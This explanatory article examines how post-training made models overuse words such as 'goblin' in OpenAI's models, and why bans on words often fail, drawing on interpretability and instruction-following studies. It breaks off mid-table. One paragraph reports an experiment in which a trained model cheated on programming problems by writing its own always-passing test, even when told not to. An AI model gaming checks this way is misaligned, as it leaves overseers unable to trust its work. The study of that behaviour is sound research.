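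A model can overuse a word without mode collapse, because its word choices can become more varied even as that word becomes more common. Suppose a model describes a problem as "complex" 90% of the time, "difficult" 9% of the time, and "nuanced" 1% of the time. If a reward raises "nuanced" to 10% and the other two shrink in proportion, the model uses "nuanced" ten times as often, but the probability that two of its descriptions use the same word falls from 82% to 69%.

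Both causes seem to contribute to the overuse of fictional names. Hamilton and Mimno found "Elias" 4 times per million words in the fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data, 53 times in the fiction in its post-training data, and 2,428 times in the stories by the four models. The name was more common in the post-training data, but something else must explain why the models used it so much more often still. "Elias", "lighthouse" and nine other typical words were also more common in the data for later stages of post-training. At least one of the 11 appeared in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of the preferred stories for preference tuning, and 10.9% of the stories for reinforcement learning.

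Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but haven't tested, that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories, and so fall back on harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers. Their comparison may also exaggerate the puzzle, because a request for fan fiction supplies the characters, while "Write a story" leaves the model to choose a name.

The "not X but Y" pattern could fit either explanation, since base models use it too. Researchers could test this by giving a base model the text that precedes the pattern in a post-trained model's output. If the base model already assigns the pattern a higher probability than a plain statement, sharpening could account for the overuse. If it assigns a plain statement a much higher probability, post-training must have promoted the pattern in some other way.

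## How did "goblin" spread through OpenAI's models?

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors, whatever the subject. OpenAI's report *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) attributes the habit to a training reward for a nerdy personality in ChatGPT. Outsiders can compare open models at different stages of training, but only OpenAI can search the rewards and training data behind its own models for the origin of a word.

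TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) gives typical examples. A few days after OpenAI's report, a writer for this Apple news site was preparing a presentation with ChatGPT when the chatbot began to mention a "spreadsheet goblin" and "little formatting goblins". It described converting PowerPoint files to Keynote as "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". In each case, "goblin" stands for a technical problem that ChatGPT could have named, and a metaphor this vague fits almost any subject.

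### The Nerdy personality

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

Use of "goblin" rose by 175%, to 2.75 times its earlier rate, but OpenAI did not publish that earlier rate. If the word had appeared in one reply in 100,000 before the rise, it would have appeared in about one in 36,000 afterward, and few users would have noticed. OpenAI says the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time.

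The habit may be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, reports goblins and gremlins in its author's chats from GPT-4o onwards. One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but OpenAI also allows that the habit may have started earlier. Reinforcement learning can only reward words a model already produces occasionally, so the model must have used "goblin" before training rewarded it.

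The word became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that some users complained it appeared in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that creature words were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. That personality's system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin".

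These two figures give the difference in rate per response:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Nerdy responses therefore used the word "goblin" about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI argues, reasonably, that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that training was the cause, because a prompt that asks for playful language will produce more whimsical metaphors in almost any model.

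### What the reward favoured

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that its models had generated during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word.

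This percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were, which matters because a word's frequency depends exponentially on the size of its bonus. OpenAI also didn't say how many datasets it examined. Sixteen out of 21 would give 76.2%, and so would 160 out of 210. If creature words made no difference to the scores, a result of at least 16 out of 21 would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time, and a chance result becomes more likely when an audit picks the most striking of several rewards. With 210 datasets, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

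The audit also doesn't show that the reward favoured the word itself. Comparing answers to the same task holds the subject constant, but an answer that mentions a goblin is probably also more playful in other ways, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again would separate the effect of the word from that of the playfulness, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon and length. In either case, the model would learn to write "goblin" more often, because training reinforces every token in a rewarded answer.

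Before OpenAI published its explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong. His guess could still be partly right. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy scores came from a reward model trained on human choices or from another model with a written description of the personality, so we don't know why the Nerdy reward favoured goblins.

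### Transfer to other prompts

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of ChatGPT's "goblin" mentions appeared in answers written without it. OpenAI therefore tracked the mention rate during training both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose together, by nearly the same proportion.

In a hypothetical example, mentions rise from 78 to 234 per 10,000 responses with the prompt and from 1 to 3 without it. Both rates triple, but the first rises by 156 and the second by 2.

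"Goblin" could have spread because a model uses the same parameters under every prompt. If training adds 1.1 to the logit of "goblin" wherever a whimsical metaphor might fit, the probability of this rare word roughly triples in all those places, because $e^{1.1}$ is about 3. To limit the habit to the Nerdy prompt, the model would have to learn to raise the logit only when that prompt is in the context. The reward never scored answers written without the prompt, so it did not encourage this restriction.

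The parallel rise is good evidence of transfer, though something else in the same training run could have increased both rates. Training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would be a better test, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe such a run.

An experiment outside OpenAI suggests that how far a habit spreads to other prompts depends on what the model has learned before. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on thousands of answers that mentioned goblins. They trained each copy of a model under a different system prompt, then tested that copy under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the goblin rate was only 10 to 17 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. When it was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the difference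 was 62 points, so the habit stayed mostly under that prompt.

On that result alone, OpenAI's goblins should have remained a Nerdy problem. But Zhao and colleagues also tried training in two stages, first on goblin answers with no system prompt and then on goblin answers with a specific one. The results are averages over three specific prompts:

| Training on goblin answers | Goblin rate under the specific prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
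|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with the specific prompt alone left the goblin rate under other prompts at 0.4%. In a model that already had the habit by default, the same training raised that rate by about 22 percentage points. Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's models if they already mentioned goblins occasionally without the Nerdy prompt. The comparison is loose because Zhao and colleagues' models learned by imitation and mentioned goblins in about half of their answers, far more than ChatGPT did.

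Zhao and colleagues attribute their results to a default persona, a usual way of responding that influences the model under every prompt. They compared the model's internal activations under each prompt with those under no system prompt. The more the activations differed, the more the habit stayed confined to the prompt it was trained under. Across goblins and three other behaviours, the correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

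They also tested transfer in reinforcement learning, using cheating instead of goblins. They trained Qwen on programming problems under a prompt describing an expert programmer, with a loophole that let it earn full reward by writing its own test that always passed. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. A reward given under one prompt can therefore change behaviour under others, although cheating on a programming problem has little in common with using a metaphor.

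### From one model's answers to the next model's training data

Transfer within a single training run explains how goblins got out of the Nerdy personality. To explain why they kept increasing from one model to the next, OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
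4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to produce the word still more readily.

Suppose reinforcement learning triples the word's frequency, from 1 in 10,000 answers to 3. If developers fine-tune the next model entirely on such answers, it starts at 3 in 10,000, and the same reward could triple that to 9. The KL penalty would not prevent this, because it limits change from the new starting model, which already uses the word more often. Real fine-tuning data is a mixture, so the growth would normally be slower. But if the examples leave out the Nerdy prompt, the next model learns to mention goblins without it.

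OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" used the same way, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The range of creatures suggests that training had promoted a type of metaphor as well as two particular words.

The released GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses excluded. The Nerdy prompt can't have caused that increase, and the fine-tuning data is an obvious candidate. However, GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected this model directly. OpenAI doesn't report how many goblin examples the fine-tuning data contained or what happens when it trains a model without them. The evidence for the loop is therefore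 weaker than the evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words.

Some outside evidence suggests that the habit was real and not confined to ChatGPT. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, plotted the use of "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" across OpenAI's models and noted that Arena had given the models no instruction against creatures. Outsiders cannot check the cause in the same way, because OpenAI did not release the rewards, the training examples or the absolute frequencies.

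### The remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If Nerdy users then received ordinary responses, total mentions of "goblin" should have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI's chart shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking at that point. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could keep such a personality and still limit how much its habits spread to other prompts. They penalized changes to how the model answers with no system prompt. In the Llama model trained as a "helpful assistant", this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%.

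The changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI employees noticed that it mentioned goblins too often as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added a rule to Codex's instructions to the model. The rule forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other animals and creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". A programmer can still get help with a game full of goblins or an app for identifying pigeons, but the model has to judge what counts as relevant.

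The rule appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to Ars Technica, as quoted by TidBITS. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* shows that the second copy comes right after a ban on platitudes of the form "I will do X, not Y". Other lines restrict emoji and em dashes, so OpenAI was using the same instructions to curb several writing habits.

The public discovered the rule before OpenAI explained it. Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted chat logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 had written "goblin" several times in one day, and Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "one of the reasons" for the rule. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, thought the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the rule, because developers keep system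 prompts as short as they can.

OpenAI published no measurement of how well the rule worked, but it published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines. Anyone could use it to run the same coding tasks with and without those lines and count how often the model mentions creatures.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* comes closest to such a test, but it used short questions and only ten answers per model and condition. It also added or removed the whole Codex prompt, so other lines could have affected the answers. Asked for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times without the prompt and never with it. Asked for a creature starting with "G", GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" three times with the prompt and never without it. GPT-5.5, the model the rule was for, never answered "goblin" to either question, with or without the prompt, so the test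 can't show whether the rule helped.

The post treated the scarcity of goblins as evidence against preference tuning as the cause. OpenAI's explanation suggests a simpler reason for the scarcity. The models habitually used goblins as metaphors, and a question that asks for the name of a creature does not call for a metaphor.

According to Druck's study, the overuse of "goblin" did not continue past GPT-5.5. This would be expected if OpenAI's changes to training worked, but the company removed the reward and filtered the data together, so it is unclear from the later models which change mattered more.

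## Why does telling a model not to use a word often fail?

OpenAI's rule against goblins is a negative instruction ("do not use X"). Such an instruction usually makes the word less likely, but often not by enough, especially if the model was already very likely to use it. Long answers also give the model more chances to use the word. A ban can therefore remove most uses and still leave at least one in most answers.

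### A test with one-word answers

The most detailed study of failed bans is Rana's *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026). Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Alibaba, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer. Some asked for a fact ("The capital of France is ___") or the end of an idiom ("Spill the ___"). Others tested everyday knowledge or described invented, sometimes surreal, scenes. Rana ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to use the obvious word.

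Rana used the version without the ban to calculate how likely the model is to answer with the word. This is the word's baseline probability, which Rana calls "semantic pressure". The model then answered each prompt 16 times with the ban in place, for a total of 40,000 answers.

| Baseline probability | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14.1% |
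| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The ban clearly helped with the most likely words, which the model would otherwise have used at least 80% of the time. But it still failed in 44% of those answers. Rana summarised the trend with a logistic curve, where $P_0$ is the baseline probability:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

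The curve rises from 5% when the baseline probability $P_0$ is 0 to 45% when it is 1. The curve fits the averages well, but prompts with the same $P_0$ often had very different results.

Rana classified each prompt as a success or failure by the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. The ban worked on 1,876 prompts and failed on 624. Among prompts where the word's baseline probability was at least 80%, the ban lowered that probability by an average of 90 percentage points in successes and 19 in failures. For a word that started at 95%, these average drops would leave it at 5% after a success and 76% after a failure.

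Some gap between successes and failures is inevitable, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word remains the model's most likely answer. But a word can often be the most likely answer with a probability of 0.45, so the definition alone doesn't explain why the ban had so little effect in failures.

### What happens inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. For each token, the model holds a vector (a long list of numbers), and every layer adds to it in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, such as "Do not". The feed-forward step then processes the vector without using any other token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest token into logits for the next token.

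The logit lens applies this final conversion early. Converting the vector after layer 10, for example, shows which word the model would produce if it had no further layers. In Rana's tests, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21, with or without the ban, and then rose quickly.

For words with a high baseline probability, the probabilities without the ban were almost identical in successes and failures, ending at 0.93 and 0.94 respectively. With the ban, the probability in successes peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22, while in failures it kept rising and reached 0.86. (The lens measures only a word's first token, which can also begin other words, so these figures can be higher than the probability of the whole word.) Even when the ban works, the forbidden word's probability first rises and falls only in the late layers.

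Because every layer adds to the vector, the word's final logit is a sum of contributions, and researchers can calculate each one separately. In layers 22 to 27, the feed-forward steps raised the forbidden word's logit, while attention in the last few layers lowered it. At layer 27, with the ban in place, the average contributions for words with a high baseline probability were:

| Outcome | Feed-forward | Attention |
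|---|---|---|
| Ban worked | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Ban failed | +12.4 | −0.8 |

This layer's contribution to the forbidden word's logit was therefore about 3.2 higher in failures than in successes, mostly because of the feed-forward step. If nothing else changed, that would multiply the word's odds by about 24. But the word's probability also depends on the logits of competing words, which Rana's figures don't include.

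The ban must affect the feed-forward steps as well as attention, because without the ban, the feed-forward contributions were nearly the same in both groups. So these figures don't show that attention enforces the ban while the feed-forward steps only supply the unwanted word.

To test for cause, Rana used activation patching, which replaces part of one run of a model with the matching part of another. Rana ran 250 of the prompts with the ban and, at the position where the answer begins, replaced the vector at one layer at a time with the vector from the run without the ban. Replacing it at layers 0 to 17 made almost no difference, because later layers could still draw on the tokens of the ban.

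When the model obeyed the ban, replacing the vector after layer 25 with one the ban had not influenced raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. The same swap after layer 27 raised it by 0.38, which is the ban's total effect because no layers remain after that point. The last two layers could therefore do most of the suppressing even when they started from a vector the ban had not influenced.

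In failures, the swap lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had made the word more likely. But the choice of prompts exaggerates this effect, because Rana drew them equally from the five ranges of baseline probability. Only a fifth of the failures in this test came from the highest range, compared with 70% in the full set, and in that range the ban lowered the word's probability on average.

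### Does naming a word make it more likely?

A popular explanation for failed bans is priming, the idea that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. The idea comes from psychology, where Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported in 1987 that trying not to think of a white bear can bring one to mind.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) called the same difficulty in chatbots the "pink elephant problem" in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. In their example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities must not discuss American ones. They wrote conversations that led towards a forbidden topic and measured how often models mentioned it.

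| Model | Mentions without the ban | Mentions with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Only the smallest model mentioned the topic more often with the ban, and by just 3 points. Castricato and colleagues then used DPO to train both OpenHermes models on pairs of answers, where the rejected answer mentioned a forbidden topic and the chosen one avoided it. After training, the 7B model mentioned the topic 17% of the time with the ban, and the 13B model 15%. Both still mentioned it 34% of the time without the ban. The test topics differed from the training topics, so the models had learned to obey bans in general. Their earlier failures may therefore have come from a lack of training rather than from priming.

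Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for priming in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They gave nine open models a topic and told them not to use a particular word, then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text and measured the word's probability. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest texts.

But the main comparison was between a recent ban and a distant one, so it can't show that a ban made the word more likely than no ban would have. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions and tend to repeat words that have just appeared. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models tested, showed little or no sign of the effect.

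Rana compared each banned word's probability with and without the ban. The ban raised the probability in 27% of failures, where the model used the word anyway, but also in 13% of successes. If the increase were equally common in both, it couldn't explain the failures. The first version of Rana's paper didn't include this comparison with successes, and Rana reran all the experiments for the corrected version.

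These percentages imply that the ban raised the word's probability on about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or 16%. The ban failed on about 41% of those prompts and 22% of the rest. Priming may therefore contribute to some failures, but most happened on prompts where the ban didn't raise the word's probability. In 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1. In another 33%, it lowered the probability by at most 0.1 or left it unchanged.

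Even the 27% may overstate priming. It includes even tiny increases, and rounding errors alone typically changed a token's probability by about 0.003. Rana's definition of failure also affects the result, because a word that starts with a probability below 20% can rarely become the model's top answer unless its probability rises. An increase was therefore almost guaranteed in the 62 failures that started below 20%. On the other 942 prompts that started below 20%, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.02 on average. Across all 1,004 prompts, the probability barely changed on average.

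Rana also tested whether failures occur because the model attends too much to the named word. An attention step gives each earlier token a weight. The named word had more weight than "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this difference in weight doesn't seem to explain the failures.

None of Rana's prompts banned an unrelated word, so the increases could also come from adding an instruction of any kind. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) included this control when it asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe scenes in which a certain concept might naturally appear. The model mentioned the concept in 10.0% of answers with no ban, 12.3% with a ban on something else, and 0% with a ban on the concept itself. However, the paper excludes answers that broke the ban from its analyses of these prompts, and if it did so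 before this count, the 0% was automatic.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a concept from the model's internal vectors. The probes detected a forbidden concept more easily than one that the prompt didn't mention, but less easily than one that the prompt asked the model to include. This fits the idea that a model must represent a word to avoid it, but it doesn't show that the representation makes the model more likely to use the word.

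The ban may still influence the surrounding text. Answers under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers without one. For example, a description of a kitchen that leaves out knives may still include chopping boards. The effect was equally small when the ban described the concept without naming it, so naming it did not cause the effect.

### Why small probabilities add up

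In Rana's test, the forbidden word was the answer to the question. For example, a model asked to name the capital of France in exactly one English word, without using "Paris", had no good alternative. A stylistic word such as "delve" is easier to avoid because it has synonyms, and a writer can replace an em dash with a comma. Bans mostly worked in *Don't Say It!*, where models could describe the target in other words. Rana's 44% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a ban on "delve" would fail.

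But a one-word answer offers only one chance to break the ban, while an essay offers many. The em dash example in the first section had 20 such chances, or openings. In general, if the model uses a word with probability $p$ at each of $n$ openings, independently, the share of answers that contain it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an answer has 40 places where a word could appear, and the model uses it in each with a probability of 10%, the word appears four times per answer on average. If a ban cuts that probability to 2%, the average falls by 80%, to 0.8. But the chance of avoiding the word in all 40 places is still only $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%, so about 55% of answers break the ban.

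| Probability at each opening | 10 openings | 40 openings | 200 openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 18% |

For answers with 40 places where the word could appear, the instruction would have to cut the word's probability at each place to about 0.13% to keep 95% of the answers free of it. Lowering the word's logit by 1.7 relative to the alternatives cuts its probability from 10% to 2%, but cutting it from 10% to 0.13% takes a reduction of about 4.5.

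The calculation assumes that the openings are independent. At the other extreme, a ban might work perfectly in 80% of answers and have no effect in the rest. It would still remove 80% of the uses, but only about 20% of answers would break it. Real models probably fall between these extremes, because once a model uses the banned word, that word becomes part of the context and can make another use more likely.

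In Freeburg's counts, DeepSeek V3 still used 1.57 em dashes per thousand words after being told not to use any, and GPT-4.1 used 3.86. At those rates, a 500-word answer would contain 0.8 em dashes on average from DeepSeek V3 and 1.9 from GPT-4.1. If em dashes occurred independently of one another, about 54% of DeepSeek V3's 500-word answers and 85% of GPT-4.1's would contain at least one.

Bans on punctuation can fail more often than bans on words, perhaps because an ellipsis fits into almost any chat message while a particular poetic word fits into few. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examines an AI companion called Lita, whose instructions forbade poetic language, including specific words and the ellipsis. It reports that the bans on words worked more reliably. The ellipsis still appeared in 13.0% of Lita's replies to users, even though her messages averaged fewer than 50 characters.

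Lita also used sensory words not on the list at more than twice the users' rate, after adjusting for message length. Banning some poetic words didn't make its language plain overall. This is only one model, so other companions may behave differently.

### Longer conversations

A longer conversation gives the model more chances to use a banned word, and the ban can also become less effective as the conversation goes on. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this with a scripted session in which models investigated a fault in a web application. In the second turn, the model read a file of eight formatting rules, five of them bans. At some point between turn 5 and turn 25, Gamage asked for a long report on the fault and checked it against the rules.

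The table gives the share of reports that obeyed the ban on bullet points, with 30 reports behind each figure:

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 13 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 43% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gamage requested the same kind of report each time, so the model had roughly as many opportunities to use bullet points at turn 25 as at turn 5. For Mistral and Qwen, the ban must have become less effective. Nemotron showed no steady trend, and because each percentage is based on only 30 reports, differences of up to about 25 percentage points could be due to chance.

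Gamage suggests that models attend less to the rules as more text accumulates after them. Another possibility is that earlier replies with bullet points serve as examples for later ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and neither explains why Gemma was unaffected.

The same file banned the word "however", and all four models obeyed that rule in at least 90% of reports at every length. Models are likely to use lists in a report on a technical fault, so a ban on bullet points has to overcome a high baseline probability. The models may seldom have used "however" in such reports anyway, but Gamage did not test them without the rule.

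Ordinary conversations show a similar decline. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations of 50 turns using instructions collected from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". Another model judged whether each reply obeyed. Across 11 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns with one instruction, and by 38% with three from the start. When the three instructions arrived one after another, accuracy fell by 63%, partly because the first replies had only one instruction to obey. Accuracy fell less in each case for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

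When a new instruction replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. The decline therefore seems to depend more on how much text follows the instruction than on the total length of the conversation, although accuracy also fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start.

As an instruction about style weakens, the model's default style can return. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes 100-turn conversations in which models were told to be sarcastic or cold. In these conversations, the sarcastic versions of DeepSeek and GPT became less hostile over time and moved closer to their usual style. All three models in the study became warmer despite instructions to be cold.

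Models can also follow an instruction less reliably as a single answer gets longer. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), models had to write 500 sections, 100 of which had to meet a special requirement, and no model got more than 40 of those 100 right. That requirement was to include something, and models may respond differently to bans. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that adding extra tasks to a prompt hardly affected how well models obeyed bans on words, although this result rests on only six prompts with such bans.

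### Long lists of banned words

Many users try to remove a model's habits by pasting a list of banned words into the prompt. Suppose a model obeys each ban in 98% of answers, and the bans fail independently. With 30 banned words, only $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, of answers will contain none of them. With 100 banned words, that share falls to 13%.

This assumes that each ban works as well in a long list as it does alone, which is probably too optimistic. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models one to 12 rules at a time, such as avoiding certain words or writing an exact number of paragraphs. With each added rule, the share of rules that the models obeyed fell on average to about 92% of its previous level. With eight rules, the models obeyed each one about 41% of the time, but all eight only 5.7% of the time.

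Vasileva found that breaking one rule had little connection with breaking another, so a single model's chance of obeying every rule is roughly the product of its success rates on each. This doesn't work for averages across models, because the models differ so much. If every model obeyed each rule at the average rate of 41%, they would obey all eight less than 0.1% of the time, far below the actual 5.7%. A model that obeys 80% of individual rules would obey all eight about 17% of the time, and a few such models are enough to raise the average.

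Each added rule also reduced the success rate for rules about structure about twice as much, relative to its initial level, as it did for rules about words. A list of banned words may therefore be easier to obey than these averages suggest.

Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of long word lists. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. The model could handle about 37 rules before the share of correct replacements fell below 95%, but only about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. Even at 95%, a text with 20 replacements would be entirely correct only 36% of the time if the errors were independent.

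Kutomanov's limit of 37 rules is for replacing words in a given text, so it may be too high or too low for a list of words to avoid in new writing. Replacement is easier in that each rule supplies the substitute, but the model also had to match each word to its substitute, whereas a ban allows any alternative.

Other tests used more varied rules. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that nearly all models became clearly less reliable when a prompt contained more than 15 rules. Kutomanov also cites tests by Eliav in which five models received between 10 and 160 rules. Once there were 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, however the list was formatted.

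None of these experiments measured how often models use banned words in ordinary prose as the list of banned words gets longer. Banning all 2,548 habits that Druck counted in Claude Opus 5.5 would take a list about 16 times as long as the longest in Eliav's tests.

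## Why do some instructions and system prompts succeed?

Some bans work almost every time. In a word-guessing game, a model that reasoned before answering followed the rules in 97% of its descriptions. In another experiment, one extra line in the prompt stopped two Claude models from using the "not X but Y" pattern. Experiments give some support to three explanations: reasoning, larger models and training on bans. Other explanations, such as short answers and the priority of system prompts, are plausible but rest mostly on inference.

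### Forbidden words in a guessing game

In Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on the card, and other players try to guess it. *Don't Say It!* took 194 cards from an Italian edition and had two open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, write the descriptions. The prompt listed the forbidden words, ruled out other words with the same root, and set a 30-word limit.

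The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules. Using the target word also counted as a failure, although the prompt didn't forbid it.

| Condition | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of forbidden words | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Forbidden words listed in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
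| Words blocked as they appeared | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Internal features steered | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Listing the words in the prompt cut Gemma's failures from 66% to about 9%. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b failed on only five cards, and it used the target word on four of them.

People also followed the rules more often when they had time to think. When they described words spontaneously, 82.1% of their descriptions contained no forbidden or related word, compared with 97.5% when they could reflect before writing. Each figure is based on only about 40 descriptions.

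Reasoning may not account for all of the model's improvement. When reasoning was on, the researchers also applied a repetition penalty to prevent loops. This penalty makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared, and a common version also counts tokens in the prompt, which here included the forbidden words. The researchers set the penalty to 1.2, which would reduce a logit of 18 to 15 and cut that token's odds about 20-fold against tokens that hadn't appeared. If they used this version, the penalty directly suppressed the forbidden words. Running the model with the same penalty but without reasoning would show how much the penalty contributed.

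The researchers also tried two ways of blocking words during generation. The first banned, from the start, every token that overlapped with the beginning of a forbidden word, an average of 469 tokens per card. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian for "for" and "the", so the software banned 2,171 tokens, many of them harmless. The second method let the model write freely and checked each finished word. If the word was forbidden, the software went back and made the model choose another.

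Both methods almost eliminated the forbidden words, so most of the remaining failures were descriptions that used the target word. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 17.5% of descriptions under either kind of blocking, compared with 3.1% when the prompt listed the forbidden words. Blocking controls only the words on its list, so a model can still fail by using a word that isn't listed.

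The last method, steering, changed Gemma's internal vectors. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks these vectors into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each forbidden word, they found the feature that responded most strongly when the model read the word. They then pushed the model's vectors away from these features as it wrote, without mentioning the forbidden words in the prompt.

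Steering raised the success rate from 34.0% to only 55.7%, and even that may overstate its effect. In a sample that people read, 45% of the steered descriptions switched into another language, such as English or French. A description in English could count as a success simply because it is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word.

Following the rules also didn't make the descriptions good. People guessed the target from 23% of the descriptions written with the forbidden words in the prompt and from 38% of those written with blocking. With just over 60 descriptions in each group, this difference could be due to chance. When people wrote the descriptions and had time to reflect, others guessed 85% of the targets.

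### One added line against "not X but Y"

Boggia tested a ban in more ordinary writing than a guessing game, using three sizes of Claude: Haiku (the smallest), Sonnet and Opus. Each model wrote speeches, argumentative essays and promotional texts in Italian on four topics. It wrote every text twice, once from a neutral prompt and once with an added line telling it to write affirmatively and avoid patterns such as "non X ma Y" ("not X but Y"). There were 72 texts in total.

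| Genre | Uses per 10,000 words, neutral prompt | Uses per 10,000 words, added line | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
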